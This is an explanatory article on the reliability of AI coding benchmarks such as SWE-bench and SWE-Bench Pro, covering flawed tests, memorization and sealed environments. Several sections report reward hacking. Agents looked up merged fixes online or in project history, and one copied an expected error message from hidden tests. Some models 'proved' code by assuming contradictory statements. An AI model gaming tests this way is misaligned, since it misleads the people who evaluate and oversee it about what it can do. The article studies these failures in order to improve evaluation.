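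|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 72.6% | At least 56 |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | About 219 | 70% | At least 75 |
| Engineers | 249 | 65.9% | At least 105 |

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, since "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The agents counted about 30 tasks with low-coverage tests and the engineers about 69. Even if the best model passed all of them, at least 26 passes would remain unexplained using the agents' count and at least 36 using the engineers'.

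Those passes must have come from tasks whose main flaw was something else. A strict test rejects only solutions that differ from the reference solution in the detail it checks. A model may choose the expected name because it is obvious, because it follows the project's conventions, or because the model saw the original code during training. Some of the tasks may also not be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) had engineers check 200 tasks that its own AI-assisted audits had flagged, and they found the complaints about 45 of them unfounded.

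Readers can't tell from the audit's published figures how much each explanation contributes, because OpenAI did not release its labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. With those labels, anyone could compare models on the sound tasks alone.

SWE-bench Verified shows the same pattern more strongly. OpenAI described the benchmark's 82 flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82. SWE-bench has repaired some tasks since the audit, which may explain a few of these passes. For the rest, either the model somehow met requirements that the engineers thought it could not know, or the engineers were too pessimistic.

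It would therefore be a mistake to correct a score by removing 30% of the tasks from the total or by counting every failure on a flawed task as a success.

### Requirements that only the tests contain

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how much agents' results worsen when a task omits a name that its tests depend on. The study uses SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software work and 35 published runs. Ding built a program that reads the tests without running them, lists every name, file path and fixed value they depend on, then checks whether an agent could have learned or inferred each one from the task. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the program's findings were right, and it found 92.9% of the cases it should have.

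In 25 of the 98 stages, at least one test depended on a name or path that the agent could neither read nor infer. Ding compared results by build unit, a group of code that has to compile together. Units with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, while comparable units without one failed in 48.4%.

The 32-point difference could partly reflect difficulty, since code that introduces many new names may also be harder to write. To isolate the effect of the name, Ding withheld one hidden name from the reference solution. The unit's tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases, so a missing name is enough to fail an otherwise correct solution. Agents still passed about a fifth of the time, so they sometimes arrive at the hidden name.

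Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents largely unchanged. If such tests make every agent fail roughly the same tasks, they lower scores without changing the order. The affected tests did change scores within individual projects, and they favoured agents that chose the same names as the original developers. A benchmark with this flaw can still show which of two agents is better when the gap is wide, but its percentages understate how much correct work they do.

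Ding also examined four other benchmarks. The problem affected a third or more of the tasks where the builders had used release notes or AI-written summaries as task descriptions, but almost none where they had screened the tasks or written tasks to fit the tests.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

False acceptances can be found only by examining code that passed, so audits of failed attempts reveal little about them. *TestJack* (2026) looks for a new test that the reference solution passes and the accepted answer fails. Such a test does not always prove the answer wrong. If it checks a requirement that the task states or any competent reader would assume, the original tests were too weak. If the task is ambiguous, its description is at fault. If the new test checks something incidental, such as the order of a list when the task doesn't ask for one, the new test should be discarded.

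*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* describes a case in which the tests accepted a wrong patch. The task was to stop a default sort order in Django from affecting how a database query groups its records. The patch did this by removing the whole mechanism, which also broke sort orders that a programmer requests explicitly. The fail-to-pass test used only a default order, and none of the pass-to-pass tests caught the error.

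The research organisation METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers can also be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR had them review human-written changes as a baseline. If they accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of the AI changes, for example, the adjusted AI rate would be 50%. The result of roughly half already includes this adjustment. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a summary of the study, reports an average gap of 24 percentage points between the merge rate and the benchmark score.

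Half is too high an estimate of false acceptances, because the maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, and poorly written code may still fix the issue. But they rejected others because the repair did not work or broke something else, and The Decoder reports that many rejections were of this kind. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code.

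*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns reviewers' demands into tests. Each task includes constraints on how the repair should be made, which the model receives before it starts. Four models produced 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, and 221 of these (34.3%) broke at least one constraint. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better than average, with 67 violations among 227 passing patches. Because the constraints were part of the task, running only the ordinary tests would have wrongly accepted all 221 patches. Most SWE-bench tasks state no such constraints, so the 34.3% does not apply to them.

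### Rewriting the tasks

Two groups have repaired SWE-Bench Pro. According to Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench ProVerified refines 102 tasks found through public reports and outside audits, and models attempted the new versions as a check. This check can miss an incomplete task description, because a model can supply a missing name from memory.

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks and had people check the repairs. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The revision counted as sound only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In all, the researchers repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89:

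| Main defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions do not state | False rejection | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | False rejection | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | False rejection | 228 | 19 |
| Tests check too little | False acceptance | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | Task too easy | 18 | 4 |
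| Other | | 15 | 6 |

The 480 affected tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but this figure and OpenAI's 30% measure different things. For 223 of the tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, such as a script that had run a project's whole test suite when a few tests were enough. Such a script can run out of memory or time, but it does not make every verdict wrong.

One repaired task had been missing only a small detail from its instructions. The task was to make Vuls, a program that looks for security weaknesses, list the applications on a Mac. When Vuls can't read an application's name, the test requires it to use the folder name without the ending, so `Sample.app` becomes `Sample`. The original instructions did not mention removing the ending, and every agent configuration failed. After the engineers added that detail, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved the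 task.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) argues that an agent has to guess when a task description says too little, and is given part of the solution when it says too much. Dan and colleagues found both problems in the same benchmark. In a task from the email program Tutanota, the instructions told the agent which block of error-handling code to change. The revised instructions state only which error users of the function should receive. The researchers dropped tasks whose tests depended on exactly how the original programmer had written the code, because no fair description was possible.

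These repairs mostly address false rejections. A blind solution that passes shows that the instructions are sufficient, but it doesn't show that the tests would reject a wrong solution. One discarded task, from Flipt, was to add a cache, a store for data that a program may need again. Its tests covered only what happens after an error, so a cache that never saved or returned anything would pass. Fixing this would have required new tests, which the engineers did not write.

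Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 remaining tasks, a score of 99.4%. Clearer instructions and better grading explain part of that, and the researchers acknowledge that models may also have memorized the original fixes. The repaired benchmark can't rank the leading systems, but it can still separate weaker ones, the lowest of which scored 87.2%.

### Comparing behaviour with a working program

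Hidden names cause no trouble if the tests check only how the program behaves. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, tests this way on 200 command-line programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite. According to *ProgramBench Vetted*, by Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, the agent receives an executable that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The agent has no internet connection and can take up to 1,000 steps and six hours.

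The tests run the new program and check its behaviour from outside, so the agent may choose its own structure, function names and even programming language. When the agent is unsure what the program should do, it can find out by trying an input on the original program. The four leading agents in the original study spent 23% to 34% of their actions on such experiments.

Unstated requirements are still a problem even with the working program, because the agent has to think of the right experiment to find them, and the tests may cover an odd combination of options that the documentation never mentions. If the original has a bug, copying the bug counts as correct. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 1,000 independent tests would solve the task only 37% of the time.

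*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that this makes the benchmark impossible, and the leading models did very badly on it at first. Counting the share of tests passed avoids the all-or-nothing rule, but many tests may check nearly the same behaviour and reward it repeatedly. Vetto's revised set of 50 tasks removes duplicate tests and uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for unfair ones.

### Having a model write the tests

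ProgramBench's tests came from an AI agent, and model-written tests are now common because having people write them is slow and expensive. *SCICODEPILE* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses them for 200 scientific programming tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex read each function's description and reference solution and wrote an average of 7.3 checks. It also replaced outside libraries with simple stand-ins so the code could run without them. The researchers kept only tasks whose reference solution ran successfully, then reviewed all 200 by hand.

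The manual review matters because GPT-5.3 Codex had the reference solution when it wrote the tests, so the tests could have required details that the description leaves out. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-ins make the tasks simpler than real scientific work, but the best model they tested solved only 12.3% of the tasks in one attempt.

*TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026) measures how well agents write tests for entire applications. It contains 165 applications with detailed specifications and an average of 74 deliberately faulty versions of each. A good set of tests passes on the correct version and fails on the faulty ones. Of the tests that leading agents wrote, 88% passed on the correct version, and a benchmark builder can find and remove the other 12% by running them on the reference solution. But the agents' tests caught fewer than 60% of the faulty versions, often because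 they lacked the combination of inputs that would reveal the fault. Running the tests on the reference solution does not expose this weakness, so a benchmark that relied on agent-written tests would tend to accept wrong solutions.

### Proving that the code is correct

Any set of tests covers a limited number of inputs. Sun, Barrett and Koyejo argue in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests* that adding more tests can never guarantee correctness in general, and that benchmarks should require mathematical proofs. A formal specification would state what must be true of the result for every permitted input. The model would write the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a computer would check the proof.

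Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, built such a benchmark from 77 textbook algorithms. They wrote equivalent specifications in three proof languages: Dafny and Verus, which find many proof steps automatically, and Lean, in which the author has to supply more of them. Models could revise their work after reading the checker's error messages, up to 15 times for Gemini 3 Flash and 8 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Another model then judged whether each verified program really used the requested algorithm:

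| Model | Language | Computer accepted the proof | Also passed the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dafny | 55.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Verus | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Lean | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Dafny | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verus | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lean | 23.4% | 11.7% |

Some of the programs that the judge rejected had cheated by assuming a statement that contradicts itself, from which anything can be proved. Proof languages let an author assume statements without proving them, but a benchmark can forbid the commands that do this. Other rejected programs were correct but used a simpler method than the task required. The specification did not rule out that method because it described only the result.

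A specification can also be wrong or incomplete. A specification for sorting, for example, must require the output to be in increasing order and to contain the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that ignored its input and always returned [1, 2, 3] would satisfy the specification. For some of the hardest problems, Zhao and colleagues removed the conditions one at a time and confirmed that each was necessary. They also report that another group found errors in 10% of the specifications in Verina, an earlier benchmark.

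*SWE-Proof* (2026) applies proofs to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even though a GitHub issue may contain only two sentences and a screenshot, without the exact definition that a textbook algorithm has. Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a patch that passed the official tests and a verified implementation that agreed with the patch. It succeeded on 57% to 85% of the tasks, depending on the proof system, and on 80% to 95% when it also received the formal specification. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out what the issue requires, though the specification may also supply details that the issue leaves out. If the specification omits a requirement, the proof checker will still accept a proof for a program that doesn't meet it.

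## Can a model score without working out the solution?

A test can confirm that a model's code works, but not that the model worked out the solution itself. The model may have seen the solution during training (contamination), or an agent may find it during the evaluation, in the environment or on the internet. Better tests don't prevent either problem; *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a new task can have weak tests, and that strong tests can grade a task whose solution the model has already seen.

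### What models remember

SWE-bench tasks come from popular public projects, and Brand and Denain note that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. Once maintainers merge a fix, later releases of the project include it. A model can therefore learn the answer from an ordinary copy of Django, even if the model's developer removed the benchmark from the training data.

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In the audit it published in February 2026, GPT-5 questioned three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task:

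1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, tests and gold patch.
2. It had 15 turns to draw out what the other model knew, and could change its questions and tactics after each answer.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. Whenever the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

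OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples they published. All three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

Given only the ID of the username task, django\_\_django-11099, Gemini produced the repair to both username checks, with the right file and line numbers. Its repair matched the one Django's developers merged, not the one suggested in the issue, so it must have learned the finished code.

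Claude's example is weaker. The model quoted a comment and several lines of code that the gold patch removes from Astropy. GPT-5's question had described what those lines did, so Claude might have been able to quote them just from knowing the pre-patch code well.

OpenAI did not publish the number of contaminated tasks. The method shows what a model can recall when someone who knows the answer questions it persistently, which may be more than it recalls when it is given only the issue and the project.

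### How much does memory raise the score?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common such recall is. They gave each model the task's ID and a small part of the issue, then revealed more of the issue round by round. Human experts checked whether the answers contained correct details that were not in the prompt. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, though this could be as little as the name of the file to change. Every model recalled details of the patch or the tests on more than 18% of tasks.

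They then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, reordering the code, rewriting some of it without changing what it did, and renaming files, functions and classes. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. The bugs and tests stayed the same.

| Model | Tasks | Original score | Disguised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | All 500 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | All 500 | 46.8% | 35.6% |
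| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | All 500 | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | The 300 with the strongest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Most of the drop came from the new names. Rewording the issue made little or no difference.

A disguise could lower scores by making the code harder to read. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release. It solved 17.27% with or without the disguise, but that is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

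The number of steps is more convincing, since the disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more steps on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks. The model therefore seems to benefit from familiarity with the older projects, but it could know a project without knowing the answer. A programmer who has used Django for years would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. In one case, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 and still wrote the same patch. The loss of 6 to 14 points combines the effects of this general familiarity and memory of particular fixes.

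### Why memory helps most on unclear tasks

If an issue describes the problem fully, a capable model can work out a fix, and remembering the original fix mostly saves effort. Memory matters more when the tests depend on a name that the issue doesn't mention.

One task, django\_\_django-14725, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and it included the parameter in its solution. An equally skilled model with no memory of Django's release notes would probably have used a different design and failed.

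Such tasks matter more as scores approach 100%. Suppose a benchmark has 90 clear tasks and 10 that depend on an unstated name. Two models solve all 90 clear tasks, but one has also memorized six of the names. It scores 96% and the other 90%, although they are equally good at programming. The strict tests described in the previous section can therefore favor models that have memorized more, as well as reject correct code.

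AI companies now acknowledge the problem when they publish results. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 has a note about evidence of memorization next to the SWE-Bench Pro score. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another set of coding tasks, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench datasets for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the suspect tasks from its main figures. Screening can miss a model that remembers the idea behind a fix but writes it differently. *SWE Atlas* found no sign that models were copying its reference solutions word for word, but says this doesn't rule out contamination.

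### Solutions within the agent's reach

An agent can also find a solution that wasn't in the model's training data. The project history stored in a task's image may extend past the task's starting point and include the repair. An agent with internet access can also find the repair on the project's public website. Programmers routinely consult both sources, so an agent may come across the answer without trying to cheat.

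Poolside found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks in its technical report were open to one of these routes. It removed the later history from the affected images before testing its own models.

The largest published measurement comes from Cursor, a company that sells a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports what happened when Cursor closed both routes. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing the intended work. An AI auditor first read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, without knowing which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the agent had found the merged repair or the repaired file on the web, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the project's history. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

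Cursor then reran the benchmark with a stricter harness. It replaced the project's history with a single starting point and restored the original history only for grading. It also blocked internet access, except to servers that supply software packages.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard setup | Strict setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
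| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-Bench Pro | | | Under 1 |

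Switching from the standard setup to the strict one changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from last of the five models to second, while Composer 2.5 fell from second to last.

Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved many tasks without the fixes it looked up. It solved about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points under the strict setup. If that setup affected only those tasks, the model solved about three-quarters of them without the fix.

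### Did the strict setup make the tasks harder?

Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, which Jain uses to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench. But on SWE-Bench Pro, the score of Cursor's own model fell the most, so the company is very unlikely to have designed the test to favor it.

A more serious concern is that the strict setup removed useful information along with the answers. Earlier history can explain why code looks odd, and online documentation can show how to use a library, so losing them could lower an honest agent's score. Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that the setup did not make the tasks much harder in general, although newer models might use documentation more.

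Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on SWE-Bench Pro in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They kept the internet off throughout and removed only the history from after each task's starting point, so the agent lost nothing that a programmer would have had at the time. They ran every model five times in the original environment.

Of 13 commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 lost the most, falling from 57.5% to 50.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3, while the other ten changed by about a point or less. The open model Qwen3-Coder Next fell 14.4 points, from 57.8% to 43.4%. Access to later history alone can therefore raise a score considerably. These figures don't measure how much of Cursor's difference came from the web, or how much of that was legitimate use.

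Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Cursor's test but 6.9 points in this one. The scaffolds and prompts differed, and both affect how often an agent looks at a project's history. Jain saw more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8% when Gupta and colleagues told it to consult the history, and 49.7% once they had removed the later changes. The size of the gap therefore depends on the test setup as well as the model.

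Cursor's figures for SWE-bench Multilingual may also overstate the problem in the current version, because Cursor used copies of the images from before SWE-bench removed later history from them.

### Sealing the environment or checking afterwards

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' history. With the switch, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at 73. This fits Cursor's finding that GPT models gained less from looking up answers, but DeepSWE also has different tasks, so copying may explain only part of the change.

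Removing the later history is easy and has almost no drawback, since no programmer could have used it when the issue was open. Blocking the internet has more drawbacks, because it makes the work less realistic and can cause the harness to reject correct code that needs a new package. Blocking only certain sites avoids some of these problems but may leave gaps. The Center for AI Safety takes this approach in its version of SWE-Bench Pro and warns that more capable models may find ways around the block.

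Artificial Analysis now gives agents internet access and checks their attempts afterwards. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a program that scans the record of each attempt on the FrontierCode benchmark for signs that the agent obtained the original solution. Clear cases score zero, and a language model reviews doubtful ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, another model reads the record of every attempt that passed. Agents may read a library's documentation and aren't penalised for searches that find nothing.

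This is closer to ordinary programming, but the score depends on the reviewer noticing every copied answer. It also gives no credit when the agent copies an answer to a task it could have solved unaided. If Cursor had scored every retrieved fix as zero, Opus 4.8 would have received about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with the 73% it achieved in the sealed environment. Zero is a reasonable penalty for breaking a rule, but a sealed run better measures what the model can do by itself.

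Hidden tests need as much protection as the solution. In Cursor's study, one agent obtained the tests and copied the expected error message into its code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version, would accept a wrong fix. One such fix was just a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests.

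### Using tasks newer than the model

Sealing the environment does not stop a model from recalling solutions it saw in training. One remedy is to use tasks that appeared after the model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so an evaluator can select only those too recent for a given model to have seen. SWE-rebench's leaderboard applies the same idea to GitHub issues.

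GPT-5.4-mini scored 17% on the new SWE-rebench tasks and 47% on SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks come from other projects and may be harder, so the 30-point difference should not be attributed to memorization. Differences in difficulty can also hide the effect of memorization. Brand and Denain mention a study of SWE-bench Multimodal in which a model did better on issues from after its training data ended, possibly because those issues were easier.

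Fresh tasks also make it harder to compare models over time. A task from March 2026 is new to a model trained in 2025 but perhaps not to one trained a year later. If the later model is tested on a newer set and scores ten points higher, either the model is better or the tasks are easier. Running both models on the newest set would settle this, but it costs money each time, and companies eventually withdraw their old models.

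A benchmark also needs both defences at once. SWE-rebench takes its tasks from merged pull requests, so the answer is already public when the task is created. A model that has never seen the answer can still look it up if it has internet access.

LiveCodeBench largely avoids contamination but is less realistic as a result. Brand and Denain object that its puzzles are self-contained, whereas most programmers work within large existing projects. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis has dropped LiveCodeBench from the Intelligence Index, its general ranking of models, in favour of tests that include economically useful work.

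### Writing new tasks and keeping them private

A task written specially for a benchmark has no public solution beforehand. DeepSWE has 113 such tasks, set in 91 active open-source projects. Epoch AI says nobody has added the solutions to the projects, and agents work without internet access. These tasks keep the realism of a large codebase, but people have to write each one and its tests by hand. OpenAI asked for benchmarks of this kind when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

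Original tasks stop being new once they are published, and HumanEval's hand-written problems have been public since 2021. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of models' results on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. The study found that models did better on the problems that most resembled training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because common exercises may also be easier.

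Keeping the tasks private protects them for longer. SWE-Bench Pro has private sets from 12 projects in addition to its public tasks, according to Scale AI. FrontierCode's tasks are unreleased. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its Intelligence Index in September. The evaluator still has to send the tasks to the company that runs the model and trust it not to train on them.

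The greater drawback of a private benchmark is that outsiders can't check it. Researchers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because they could read the tasks, tests and solutions. A private benchmark could have just as many faults without any outsider noticing. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 68.5% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, but Ganhotra notes that it disclosed nothing about what the tasks were or how it had checked them.

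Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including those from private benchmarks, should come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated details the tests require and what the builders did to prevent leaks. If some tasks are known to be cleaner than the rest, the record should give a separate score for them. A company could provide all of this without releasing the tasks. Readers would still have to take the company's word for the results unless it let an independent reviewer inspect a sample.
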